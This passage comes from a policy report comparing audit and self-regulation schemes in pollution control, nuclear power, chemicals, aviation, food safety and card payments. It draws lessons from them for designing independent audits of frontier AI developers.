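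The changes probably also depended on one another. If auditors received higher fees but nobody repeated their readings, they could invent the numbers and keep the money or hand some of it back to the factory. If the colleges repeated readings but factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring an auditor business. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the laboratory tests would have a reason to skip them.

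The bonus began a year after the other changes, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution had been falling at factories with assigned auditors, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the other factories, when the bonus began. Since auditors usually understated pollution, the higher figures were probably more accurate. However, the researchers did not assign the bonus at random, so another change at the start of the year could have contributed.

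The evidence on rechecks alone is more tentative. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently rechecked reported more accurately at factories that still paid them directly. They may have realised that a recheck could happen there too.

Gujarat's regulator approved changes to its audit rules in 2012 and issued a revised scheme dated January 2015, according to 3ie. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the new rules require random assignment of auditors and rechecks of their work. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effects could fade if the people doing the rechecks start colluding with auditors.

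### Honest auditors in a lax market

Some auditors reported accurately even when factories chose and paid them. *What Does Reputation Buy?*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, compares 17 audit firms that worked under the old system. Fifteen of them understated pollution on average, the worst by 1.5 standard deviations, but a few firms' reports were close to the truth.

More accurate auditors seem to have earned more, even though most clients wanted low readings. A firm at the 75th percentile for accuracy received about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, and its clients incurred about 22% fewer costly penalties. The paper suggests that cleaner factories hired trusted auditors to show the regulator that they had little to hide. With only 17 audit firms, the difference in pay could be due to chance. The link with penalties is statistically clearer, but it may partly reflect which factories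 chose which auditors.

If this explanation is right, careful clients pay for a credible report and the dirtiest clients choose a lenient auditor, so an auditor's reputation helps most where the audit is least needed. Even if an AI audit scheme published every auditor's record, some developers might deliberately choose the auditor with the worst record.

### Supply chains, exhaust tests and credit ratings

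Multinational companies often require outside audits of working conditions at their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when the audit team included someone who had audited the factory before, had less experience or training, or was all male.

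These results are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because nobody assigned the auditors or the payment arrangements at random. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may be better run, and a returning auditor may find fewer problems because the factory fixed those from the last visit. The study also counts reported violations, which may differ from actual ones. But its finding about payment fits the Gujarat result, and its finding about returning auditors is plausible because they may become friendly with managers or keep looking at the same few things.

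*Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014) reports that auditors with more audit-specific training found more violations, but those with higher educational credentials did not. For AI, this suggests that a doctorate in machine learning would be a poor substitute for practice at auditing.

Errors in these audits can be disastrous. Short and colleagues recount that in 2012 auditors certified a factory in Pakistan under SA8000, a working-conditions standard created by a nonprofit. Weeks later, a fire killed hundreds of workers there, some trapped behind locked emergency exits and barred windows. The locked exits and barred windows violated the standard, and an auditor could have noticed them without special equipment.

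Vehicle emissions testers can please a client by retesting a borderline car until it seems to pass, or by secretly putting a cleaner car in its place. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, found that 27 American states outsource these tests to multiple licensed private firms, while 11 use state-run facilities. Short and colleagues cite a 2013 study of competition among such testers, by Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, as evidence that auditors become more lax when they face more competitors.

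Like the tester with the borderline car, an AI auditor could repeat a test and report only the run that met the standard, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. A scheme could prevent this by fixing the number of runs in advance and requiring auditors to record every one.

Competition may also have made credit ratings less reliable. Moody's and S&P long dominated corporate debt ratings, until a third agency, Fitch, gained a substantial share of the market. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as Fitch grew, the two older agencies' ratings rose, tracked corporate bond yields less closely, and became worse at predicting default. The loss of accuracy is the most worrying change, because higher ratings alone could have meant that companies were becoming safer.

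Economists disagree about whether competition has this effect. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) sets out the opposing view, that agencies won't inflate ratings because doing so would damage their reputation. Fitch's growth may also have coincided with other changes in the market. The effect may also depend on which agency is competing. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of governments' credit ratings from 2000 to 2016, found that S&P's and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after another agency, DBRS, did. It also found signs that pressure from regulators weakens the temptation to inflate ratings. These studies are a reason not to rely on competition to keep AI auditors honest, though they don't justify giving one auditor a monopoly.

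### What each rule has behind it

The evidence supports some rules for auditors much better than others.

| Rule | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The scheme assigns auditors | Gujarat experiment | Strong as part of the package, unknown alone |
| A common fund pays a fee that covers the work | Gujarat experiment; supply-chain audits | Strong as part of the package; observational support for not letting the audited party pay |
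| Someone independent repeats part of the audit | Gujarat experiment, including auditors' response to recent rechecks | Strong as part of the package, tentative alone |
| Auditors earn more for accuracy | Jump in reported pollution when the bonus began | Moderate |
| Auditors rotate | Supply-chain audits | Modest, and insufficient alone |
| Auditors train in audit skills | Supply-chain audits | Modest, and insufficient alone |

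Rotation and training were not enough in Gujarat's old system, where auditors were qualified and subject to a three-year limit, but 29% of readings were still falsely reported as compliant. An auditor who must leave one factory after three years can still want a reputation for leniency with the next. Rules about who chooses and pays the auditor should therefore come first, although supply-chain audits suggest that rotation and training could improve a scheme that already has such rules.

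### From factories to AI models

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. An AI scheme would differ from theirs in what auditors measure, how many auditors there are and what happens to those that fail.

Rechecks worked in Gujarat because two people with the same equipment could measure the same pollutant at the same place. Parts of an AI audit can also be repeated. A second auditor could rerun tests on a saved copy of the model or compare the release records with the developer's stated procedure. Rerunning tests is in one respect easier than rechecking a factory, because a saved model doesn't change from day to day as wastewater does.

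The conclusion that matters most to a buyer, however, is often a judgement, such as whether a model's safeguards would stop a skilled attacker. If a second auditor disagrees, there may be no measurement that settles who is right. Agreement between them is also weak evidence if both used the same methods. A bonus for matching the second opinion could therefore reward an auditor for guessing what a colleague will think instead of looking for dangers the colleague might miss. It would be safer to tie bonuses to findings that others can reproduce, and to publish the reasoning behind judgements so other experts can criticise it.

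Rechecks would also be infrequent for AI auditors because there are so few AI developers. In Gujarat, an auditor with ten factories made 30 visits a year and could expect the colleges to recheck about six of them. An AI auditor with two clients a year and the same 20% chance of a recheck would face one every two and a half years on average. A scheme for frontier developers would probably have to recheck part of every audit, which would cost more per audit but give auditors a regular reason to be careful.

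Random assignment needs a pool of qualified auditors who have no stake in the result. Gujarat had dozens of certified firms, and more of them wanted to take part than the researchers could use. Frontier AI has few qualified auditors. Suppose there are five, but two have sold advice to a developer and a third works closely with its main rival. That leaves two, and the developer can try to win the favour of both before the draw. If one does the audit, only the other can recheck it, and because they may swap roles the following year, each has a reason to go easy on the other. A scheme could avoid this by having a university or government institute do the rechecks and barring it from competing for audits, as Gujarat did with the engineering colleges.

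Duflo and colleagues suggest that reputation can discipline auditors better when there are only a few of them, but they add that recent American experience shows reputation isn't enough without oversight. A scheme could pay a fixed fee from a common fund even if there were only one qualified auditor.

AI auditors may also need a long time to learn how a developer works. For complex clients, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year. This suggestion conflicts with the supply-chain evidence on returning auditors, but that evidence concerns individuals, not audit firms. A scheme could let an audit firm keep a client for several years while replacing some of the team at each audit. This would preserve knowledge of the developer's systems and bring in people with no ties to its managers.

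Finally, a developer that expected an assigned auditor to find serious problems could stay out of a voluntary scheme. Even in Gujarat, where factories had a legal duty to submit audits, about 30% failed to do so in the first year, often without punishment, and the reform did not clearly change that. Proposals to stop developers choosing their assessors would therefore work best where buyers, insurers or the law penalize developers that go without an audit or leave the problems it finds unfixed. The Gujarat factories that cleaned up were mainly those that faced closure or the loss of their electricity.

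## Safety programmes in nuclear power and chemicals

American nuclear utilities and chemical companies set up their own safety programmes, whereas Gujarat's factories submitted to audits because a court required it. Both American industries acted after one company's accident had damaged the whole industry. The nuclear programme sent inspectors into plants, graded the plants and confronted chief executives with the results. The chemical programme let companies assess themselves for about 15 years before it required outside audits.

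### A shared reputation

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies that had nothing to do with the leak suffered too. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and that only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. Jennifer Nash studied the environmental codes of American trade associations and found them only in industries that the public and government considered unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

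Companies that share a reputation have reason to want a common safety programme, but they may not have reason to carry it out. Suppose each of five companies can pay 3 for a precaution that lowers its chance of an accident by one percentage point, and an accident costs the company responsible 200 and each of the other four 100. On average, the precaution saves the company that pays for it 2 and the others a total of 4, so no company would take it for its own benefit alone. If all five take it, each comes out 3 ahead, but a company that skips it while the other four pay comes out 4 ahead. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and any penalty larger than 1 for skipping the precaution would solve it.

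A common label also helps careless companies escape notice, which King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". A heavy polluter can join to look like everyone else, and a member can relax once outsiders stop asking questions. Companies that never join still benefit if the industry's reputation improves. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, links these problems to the fact that a failure often harms the whole industry. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, found similar collective action problems in a study for an Australian research council.

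The motive disappears if customers blame only the company responsible. Its rivals might then gain from the accident by winning its customers.

### Peer evaluation at nuclear plants

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, and that December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit whose board consists mainly of their chief executives. Officials told Joseph Rees, who studied the change in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), that before the accident each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". Rees argued that the utilities united partly against the threat from unsafe operators among them.

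Three decades later, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011), in *Changing Business as Usual*, examined INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. At that time INPO sent a team of about 20 people to evaluate each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Roughly a third of the team were permanent inspectors, another third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit.

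For each evaluation, the team spent two weeks studying data from the site, two at the plant and one writing its report, and might spend another going over it with INPO's president. Inspectors watched operators in simulator exercises and, where possible, saw the plant start up or shut down. They also examined maintenance, engineering, training and how well the staff corrected their own mistakes. INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want people to treat safety as a matter of ticking boxes.

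The plant then had to state in writing what it would do about each problem. INPO followed weak plants more closely and arranged help from other utilities. It also posted useful lessons on a private website without naming the plant.

INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% of grades were 1, another 40–50% were 2, and 10–15% were 3 or 4. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

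Once a year, INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them the grade of every site. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and executives with low grades typically described how they would improve. At a larger dinner, INPO announced only the plants with a 1, a grade that a former head of nuclear operations at one utility compared to an Academy Award.

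These meetings seem to have held executives' attention. Claims Journal (2010) quoted Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, which owned both coal and nuclear plants. He said he was always clear about what was going on at the company's two reactors in Michigan, and "less so" about two of its coal units in Ohio. Part of the difference may be that reactors are more dangerous than coal units.

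### Insurance and the regulator

Utilities had financial reasons to cooperate with INPO, as well as a wish to avoid embarrassment. They insured their plants against damage and interruptions through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which charged lower premiums for sites with top INPO grades. The insurer's staff could read the grades at INPO's office but not take copies. No utility ever left INPO, but one that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from elsewhere, and the insurer's board would have considered cancelling the utility's cover.

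INPO also met four times a year with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can close a plant, and told it about serious problems at particular sites. The best-known case is Peach Bottom, a plant owned by Philadelphia Electric. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported widespread safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. Dissatisfied with the company's response, INPO followed up with more inspections, meetings and letters. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. When Philadelphia Electric proposed a plan for restarting it, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

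The industry took this as proof of INPO's power, although management changed in 1988, more than three years after the first reports, and the plant closed only after a federal order. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, INPO persuaded companies in other cases during its first 15 years to shut plants or delay their start-up until they had resolved specific safety issues. Executives who received such a request knew that the NRC could order them to comply.

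This oversight was expensive. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, or just under $1 million for each of the 104 reactors. The per-reactor figure is close to the minimum cost that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a single AAL-2 audit. INPO had about 400 employees, some 60 of them on long-term loan, and matched the industry's salaries to recruit inspectors who knew at least as much as the people they inspected.

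### The case against secrecy

Nuclear plants performed better after INPO's founding. They had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and *Changing Business as Usual* reports that collective radiation accident rates fell by a factor of six from their 1980s level. The oil spill commission gives INPO part of the credit, but how much it deserves is uncertain because the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and every utility joined INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison.

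Secrecy makes INPO's contribution even harder to judge. People who live near a plant with a grade of 4 can't find out its grade, and independent researchers can't check whether low grades predict accidents. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a nonprofit that has long criticised the industry's safety record, has faulted both INPO and the NRC for inspecting some plants with too little rigour and scepticism. It has also asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it. Outsiders can't check these criticisms without the grades and reports.

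The argument for secrecy is that staff speak more openly to inspectors, and executives accept blunter criticism, when their conversations won't be published. This is plausible, and the NRC and insurers also inspect the plants, which limits the risk of secrecy. But a secret grade can't serve as a credential for customers or neighbours. An AI scheme could publish whether a developer met the standard and keep the detailed criticism private, which would preserve some of the candour.

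### Responsible Care without outside audits

The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, began in Canada in 1985. Members of the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council), ratified their version in October 1989 and made participation a condition of membership. The American version had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them.

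The codes required activities rather than results. Companies had to reduce waste continually, for example, but King and Lenox point out that they could meet this requirement by using less paper in their offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the assessments. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but never had.

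King and Lenox tested Responsible Care with a federal database in which American factories report their emissions of toxic chemicals. They studied 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of these companies took part in the programme, and because they were large, they owned about a third of the plants. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

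For each branch of the industry and each year, they estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit. A plant scored badly if it emitted more than that, and a company's score was the average for its plants, weighted by size. They then compared how quickly the scores of members and non-members improved after 1990, allowing for each company's size, its focus on chemicals, its starting level of pollution and how many business students recognised its name or brands.

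Companies were more likely to be members if they were large, well known or polluted more than others in their branch. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, by about a twentieth of a standard deviation a year. In a separate company-level comparison of total emissions, the yearly rate of reduction rose after 1990 by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about 2 for members.

King and Lenox are cautious about claiming that membership made companies worse. When they controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because this method relies on the few companies that joined or left. Members may also have looked dirtier in 1990 because they reported their emissions more carefully. King and Lenox are more confident that the programme did not speed up its members' progress.

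Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought this evidence too weak because companies choose whether to join. If those that found pollution hardest to cut were the ones that joined, members would compare badly with non-members even if the programme helped them. In a working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, they therefore looked for influences on membership that would not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. For instance, local pressure on a company's New Jersey plant might lead the company to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme although nothing else there had changed.

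With this method, they found that membership did not reduce pollution on average at 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7–9%, enough to cancel about a year of the average plant's progress. The method assumes that cleaner technology at one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up the company's others. The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), expanded the sample to 3,278 plants. Later researchers cite it as evidence that the programme made pollution worse.

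The programme may have done more to prevent accidents than to reduce routine pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used a similar method on 2,963 plants, and other economists cite the study as a case where self-regulation improved members' performance. Such a difference would make sense because an explosion can destroy the company's own plant, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people.

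### A better reputation without cleaner plants

Responsible Care seems to have helped with the problem that led to its creation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* studied how much one chemical company's accident harmed other companies. This harm increased after a major crisis in the industry and decreased once the companies had formed Responsible Care. Fading memories of the crisis may also explain part of the decrease.

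Together with the pollution studies, this should warn anyone designing a shared credential. King and Lenox observe that fishermen who deplete a fishery lose their own catch, whereas chemical companies were protecting a reputation, which a trade association can improve by changing what people think. A credential could likewise calm buyers and governments after an AI accident without making any model safer. Developers would then have what they wanted from the credential and less reason to ask for stricter audits.

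### What outside certification changed

From 1996, members of the association could volunteer for a peer review, but it did not measure emissions or identify violations, according to a draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). In 2002 the association announced that outside certification would become mandatory. The scheme started in 2005, and every member had to complete audits of its headquarters and facilities by the end of 2007. Accredited firms carried out the audits, and members had to renew their certificates every three years. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a federal report credited King and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme.

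In the published version of the study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared emissions at 821 plants inside and outside the programme from 1996 to 2010. They found no statistically discernible average effect of certification, and the result held across several methods of analysis. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, examined accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same period and also found no statistically significant average effect. Both studies could have missed a modest benefit, especially the second, because serious accidents are rare.

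The result may be due to what the auditors certified. They confirmed that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but the standard set no emissions target, so a company with modest goals and good paperwork could pass.

Auditing management systems may still be useful in some cases. The chemical certificate followed the model of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. In a draft, Vidovic and colleagues describe two studies of that standard as the most systematic. Both found that certified plants cut emissions more than others, although another study found no such link. The chemical industry's certificate may also have come too late to add much. By 2002 the law required 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, and it applied to non-members as well.

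### Why the outcomes differed

The two industries differed in nearly every respect that might explain the results.

| Possible cause | Nuclear utilities | Chemical companies |
|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | 26, all members | About 1,500, of which 130–160 were members |
| Likeness | A few reactor designs at fixed sites | Products from industrial gases to synthetic fibres |
| Competition for customers | Little | Direct |
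| Sanctions | Criticism from peers, higher premiums, possible loss of insurance | Expulsion, which the association never used |
| Regulator in reserve | The NRC learned of serious problems and could shut a plant | Government regulation, but no similar link to the programme |

Two cases can't separate the effects of five causes that all favour the same outcome. Any one of them could have been decisive, or INPO may have needed all five. Researchers also judged the programmes by different tests. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that nearly all companies in a concentrated industry tend to adopt a programme at the same time, which makes its effects hard to identify. INPO's good reputation therefore rests mostly on the industry's improvement over time. Responsible Care would also look successful by that test, since the chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half between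 1987 and 1996. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed this progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

Some evidence helps to narrow the possible explanations. Having few, similar companies was not enough, because the nuclear industry had few companies before Three Mile Island, yet each utility kept to itself. Peer pressure was not enough either. The chemical association held thousands of meetings a year where leading companies could press the laggards, but it had only self-assessments to identify them. INPO's executives, by contrast, had grades from inspectors who had spent two weeks at the plant.

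The case for a regulator in reserve is stronger. King and Lenox quote Rees calling the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The oil spill commission describes how electric utilities managed toxic coal ash under a voluntary plan while the federal environmental agency stepped back from regulating it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. Like nuclear operators, these utilities faced limited competition, but that evidently wasn't enough to make a voluntary programme work. From 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme four years later and called it "fundamentally flawed". The oil spill commission chose both cases as warnings, so they don't show how often such programmes succeed.

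Of these causes, competition matters most for the comparison with AI. Nuclear utilities seldom competed for customers, so a utility that closed a reactor for repairs did not lose its market to another member of INPO. In the five-developer example, this corresponds to a *g* close to zero. Limited competition also explains why utilities could lend one another inspectors. When the oil spill commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling, the head of the federal drilling regulator warned that companies might not want inspections to expose confidential technology to competitors.

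Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies and, possibly, a shared reputation. Askell and colleagues list large shared losses among the conditions that help AI companies cooperate, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites the damage from an "AI Three Mile Island" as one reason for a specialised insurer. But AI developers compete for the same customers, and an engineer on loan from one of them could learn another's secrets during an inspection. An AI scheme would therefore need inspectors who don't work for rivals, and stronger penalties. In the example of the five companies, a penalty just above 1 was enough. If skipping the precaution also let a company take business worth 5 from its slower rivals, the penalty would have to be more than 6.

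## One audit accepted by many buyers in aviation, food and card payments

INPO and Responsible Care began in industries that feared for their reputations. Airlines, food suppliers and shops that take cards came under common audits because each had several partners or customers who insisted on checking its safety, and who all eventually agreed to accept the same check.

### Airlines that audited one another

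Under a code-share agreement, an airline sells seats under its own name on a flight that another airline operates, so it has a stake in the other airline's safety. In 1998 Swissair Flight 111, a code-share flight with the American airline Delta, crashed off Nova Scotia and killed 229 people. Lopez reported that the US transport department's inspector general then complained that safety was "not currently treated as a major factor" in approving such agreements. *Aviation Safety* (2005), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, says that a rule introduced in 2000 required American airlines to audit each foreign partner every two years to keep permission for the code-share.

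These audits overlapped, since six American airlines had 18 foreign partners in common, and each audit cost $50,000–70,000 on average. According to Learmount, the airlines' trade association, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), claimed that airlines worldwide were going through more than 70,000 audits at a cost of over $3 billion. That is about $43,000 per audit, close to GAO's range, but it isn't clear what period the claim covers. *The interaction of private and public regulatory governance*, a case study of IATA's safety programmes, gives the same sum as the cost of redundant audits over the whole of the 1990s.

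IATA started work on a common audit, the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA), in 2000. Kelly reports that 12 task forces with 130 members contributed. They borrowed heavily from the standards of the United Nations aviation agency and from an American airline association's rules for code-share reviews. The standard had to be strict enough to replace the existing audits without putting airlines off. IATA's officials settled on one that, in their words, "every well managed airline would meet".

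*Delving Into IOSA* (Rosenkrans, 2010) describes how the audit worked at the time. The airline chose one of eight accredited audit firms, which could also sell it advice beforehand. The auditors compared its operations with about 900 standards and recommended practices, and a first audit could produce anything from no findings to more than 400. The airline had 12 months to fix the problems. Once it had, IATA listed the airline on a public registry for two years. The airline owned the full report and decided who could read it.

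Few airlines volunteered at first. Qatar Airways was the first to join the registry, in September 2003, but IATA completed only 39 audits in 2004. That autumn the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed that American airlines could rely on IOSA audits of their foreign partners. This saved them money because the partner then paid for the audit. IATA also waived its management fees in 2005. Even so, only 66 of its 265 members had undergone an audit by that June.

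IATA then made the audit a condition of membership. Airlines had to sign a contract with an auditor by the end of 2006, complete the audit by the end of 2007 and fix every finding by the end of 2008. Sobie reported that in January 2007, when 117 of IATA's 250 members still had no audit, IATA expelled six airlines that had missed the first deadline. By April 2009 all 224 remaining members were on the registry, according to IATA (2009), and 21 airlines had resigned or lost their membership.

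Most members waited until they had to choose between the audit and their membership, so the credential did not spread by itself once enough rivals held it. However, 84 airlines outside IATA had also joined the registry by then, and the threat of expulsion can't explain their decision. They needed partners, and IATA (2023) notes that IOSA is a condition of joining any of the three global airline alliances and that several countries have written it into law.

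The savings were smaller than the early estimates implied. By September 2010, IATA estimated that its 1,004 completed audits had saved 1,810 audits by code-share partners. Each common audit replaced fewer than two others, compared with 20 in the earlier example of developers and buyers. The later total of over 6,400 in IATA's *Request IOSA Audit Report* is less than a tenth of the original figure of 70,000. Either that figure included many audits of other kinds, or much of the duplication continued. Some partners did keep checking for themselves. United Airlines ran its own audits in the years between IOSA audits, although a British Airways manager said that airline might never need to audit a registered partner.

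### Whether audited airlines are safer

In 2025, airlines on the registry had 0.98 accidents per million flights, compared with 2.55 for other airlines, according to a fact sheet from IATA (2026). In the association's annual safety report, IATA (2026), 30 of the year's 51 accidents involved registered airlines. Together, these figures imply that registered airlines made roughly four-fifths of all flights.

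Much of this gap may have existed before the audits, because airlines that can pass an audit tend to have newer aircraft, more money and stricter regulators at home. IATA (2005), Bisignani's *We Need to Do Even Better* (2006) and IATA's 2009 announcement allow a rough check, since they give hull losses (aircraft damaged beyond economic repair) per million flights.

| Year | IATA members | All airlines | Members' rate compared with all airlines | Progress of the audits |
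|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 27% lower | 39 audits during the year |
| 2005 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 54% lower | 66 members audited by June |
| 2008 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 36% lower | Nearly all members audited |

Members were already safer in 2004, when most of them had no audit, and their advantage did not grow steadily as the audits spread. Hull losses are rare, so a few crashes can change these figures a lot. The comparison is also harder because 21 airlines left, and expelling a weak airline improves the members' average without making any aircraft safer.

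Accident rates also vary by region. GAO reports that the hull-loss rate in 2004 was 0.29 in North America and 5.32 in the Middle East, a far larger difference than the one between registered and unregistered airlines, so comparing airlines within one region is more informative. In sub-Saharan Africa in 2014, the 27 registered airlines had 1.95 accidents per million flights and the others had 19.62, according to AirlineRatings' *2014*. This is the most favourable evidence for IOSA, but an African airline with good finances and foreign partners would probably have been safer than other airlines in the region even without the audit. A stronger test would follow each airline's record before and after its first audit, using airlines that joined later for comparison.

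The audits probably did some good, because airlines changed their practices to pass them. US Airways had full-time staff preparing for six to eight months before each audit. No one knows how many accidents the audits prevented.

The crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407 near Buffalo, New York, which killed 50 people in February 2009, also exposed a weakness in how people used audit results. Colgan was on the registry at the time. Rosenkrans recounts that auditors from IATA's programme and the US Department of Defense had found the airline's system for checking itself ineffective, and that in September 2007 Colgan completed a plan to correct its IOSA findings. Accident investigators thought an effective system might have caught problems with pilots' training records. The FAA inspector responsible for Colgan knew about the audits but had no copies of the reports and believed the IOSA findings were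 minor. An AI scheme that keeps its full reports private could avoid this problem by sending them to the regulator automatically.

IOSA also let airlines choose and pay their auditors for about two decades, the same arrangement that led to many false reports in Gujarat. The separate audits it replaced were hardly better. GAO estimated that a quarter of US airlines' audits of their partners found no problems, which an FAA official considered questionable. It also estimated that 68% of findings lacked complete records of a correction, whereas IOSA required such records.

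IATA's *Risk-Based IOSA Executive Brief* announced that the association would phase out the audit firms by the end of 2024 and engage auditors directly. In 2025, 229 audits under the new system found twice as many departures from the standards, on average, as conventional audits, although they covered fewer standards. This looks like the Gujarat result, but IATA also retrained the auditors and directed them to the riskiest parts of each airline, so the change in who hires them may not be the cause. IATA also has a conflict of interest, because the airlines elect its board. In its *IOSA FAQs* (2022), IATA responds to this concern by saying that its auditors are independent and follow conflict-of-interest rules.

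### Food retailers and their rival standards

Supermarkets had a similar problem with their suppliers. A company that sold frozen vegetables to eight chains could face eight audits of the same factory, each using a different checklist. In 2000, after a series of food scares, several international chains founded what became the Global Food Safety Initiative (GFSI).

The retailers already had competing food safety standards. GFSI wrote a guidance document that set out what a sound standard must contain, then compared existing schemes with it and recognised those that matched. A presentation by Swoffer lists the first four as BRC, IFS, Dutch HACCP and SQF. Each scheme kept its own text, auditors and certificates, and GFSI itself did not certify factories.

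The recognition had little influence on buyers for the first seven years. In 2007, eight retailers, including Walmart, Carrefour and Tesco, agreed to accept a certificate under any recognised scheme, according to the Government of Manitoba's *Global Food Safety Initiative (GFSI)*. This reduced suppliers' costs but did not require them to get a certificate. In 2008, Walmart became the first retailer to require one, FoodChain ID's *What is GFSI?* reports. An auditor quoted in Food Quality & Safety's *Global Food Safety Initiative Improves Organizational Culture, Efficiency in Food Industry* recalled that manufacturers whose systems had hardly changed in ten years suddenly "faced the real prospect of losing a lot of business". By 2021, 12 recognised programmes had issued more than 150,000 certificates in 162 countries.

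Acceptance was still incomplete. Food Engineering's *GFSI Update* warned processors that certain customers may prefer a specific scheme, so a supplier certified under a different one could still need another audit.

A salmonella outbreak in 2008 and 2009 showed what can happen when buyers rely on a poor audit. Products from the Peanut Corporation of America made more than 700 people ill and may have contributed to nine deaths. The company had paid an auditor from AIB International, who rated its plant in Georgia "superior". Kellogg relied on such audits. Nestlé sent its own inspectors to the company's plants in 2002 and 2006 and decided not to buy from the company. The peanut company's executives had also shipped products after tests found salmonella, and its chief executive was later sentenced to 28 years in prison.

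The auditor was using AIB's own programme, not a scheme that GFSI recognised, so the case doesn't count directly against GFSI. But suppliers usually pay for audits under the recognised schemes too. The case also shows the drawback of shared audits, because Nestlé avoided the mistake by repeating work that a shared credential is meant to eliminate. A scheme could keep some of that protection by letting large buyers inspect a few credential holders each year and requiring them to share their findings with the other buyers.

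### Card networks and the shops that depend on them

According to Worldpay, in 1999 Visa announced security rules for businesses that handle its customers' card data, and the rules took effect in 2001. MasterCard, American Express and Discover soon wrote their own. A shop that took all four cards then had to follow four sets of rules for the same tills and computers.

Visa and MasterCard aligned their programmes in December 2004 as the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). MasterCard's John Verdeschi said security had turned out to be a "noncompetitive issue", according to SC Magazine's *Visa and MasterCard act to align data protection*. This is believable because a thief who breaks into a shop's computers can usually steal both networks' card numbers, so neither network gains much from the other's weak rules. Verizon's *The history of PCI compliance* reports that the card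 companies announced a joint council in 2006 to maintain the standard.

A shop can take cards only under a contract, so the networks did not have to persuade shops one at a time. Hospitality Technology's *Credit Report* describes fines of up to $500,000 per incident for serious violations, such as storing all the data from a card's magnetic strip. The network fines the bank that handles the shop's card payments, and the bank can pass the fine on to the shop if their contract allows. The network can also ban the shop from taking its cards, and few shops could do without them. Verdeschi said the fines were only for cases where adoption wasn't already happening.

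Assessors nonetheless approved companies from which criminals then stole card data. An assessor judged the payment processor Heartland compliant in 2008, and in January 2009 Heartland disclosed that intruders had stolen card data. They had taken more than 100 million card numbers. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies, then restored it a few months later after a new assessment. The retailer Target passed an assessment in September 2013, and that November attackers began stealing data on about 40 million of its customers' cards.

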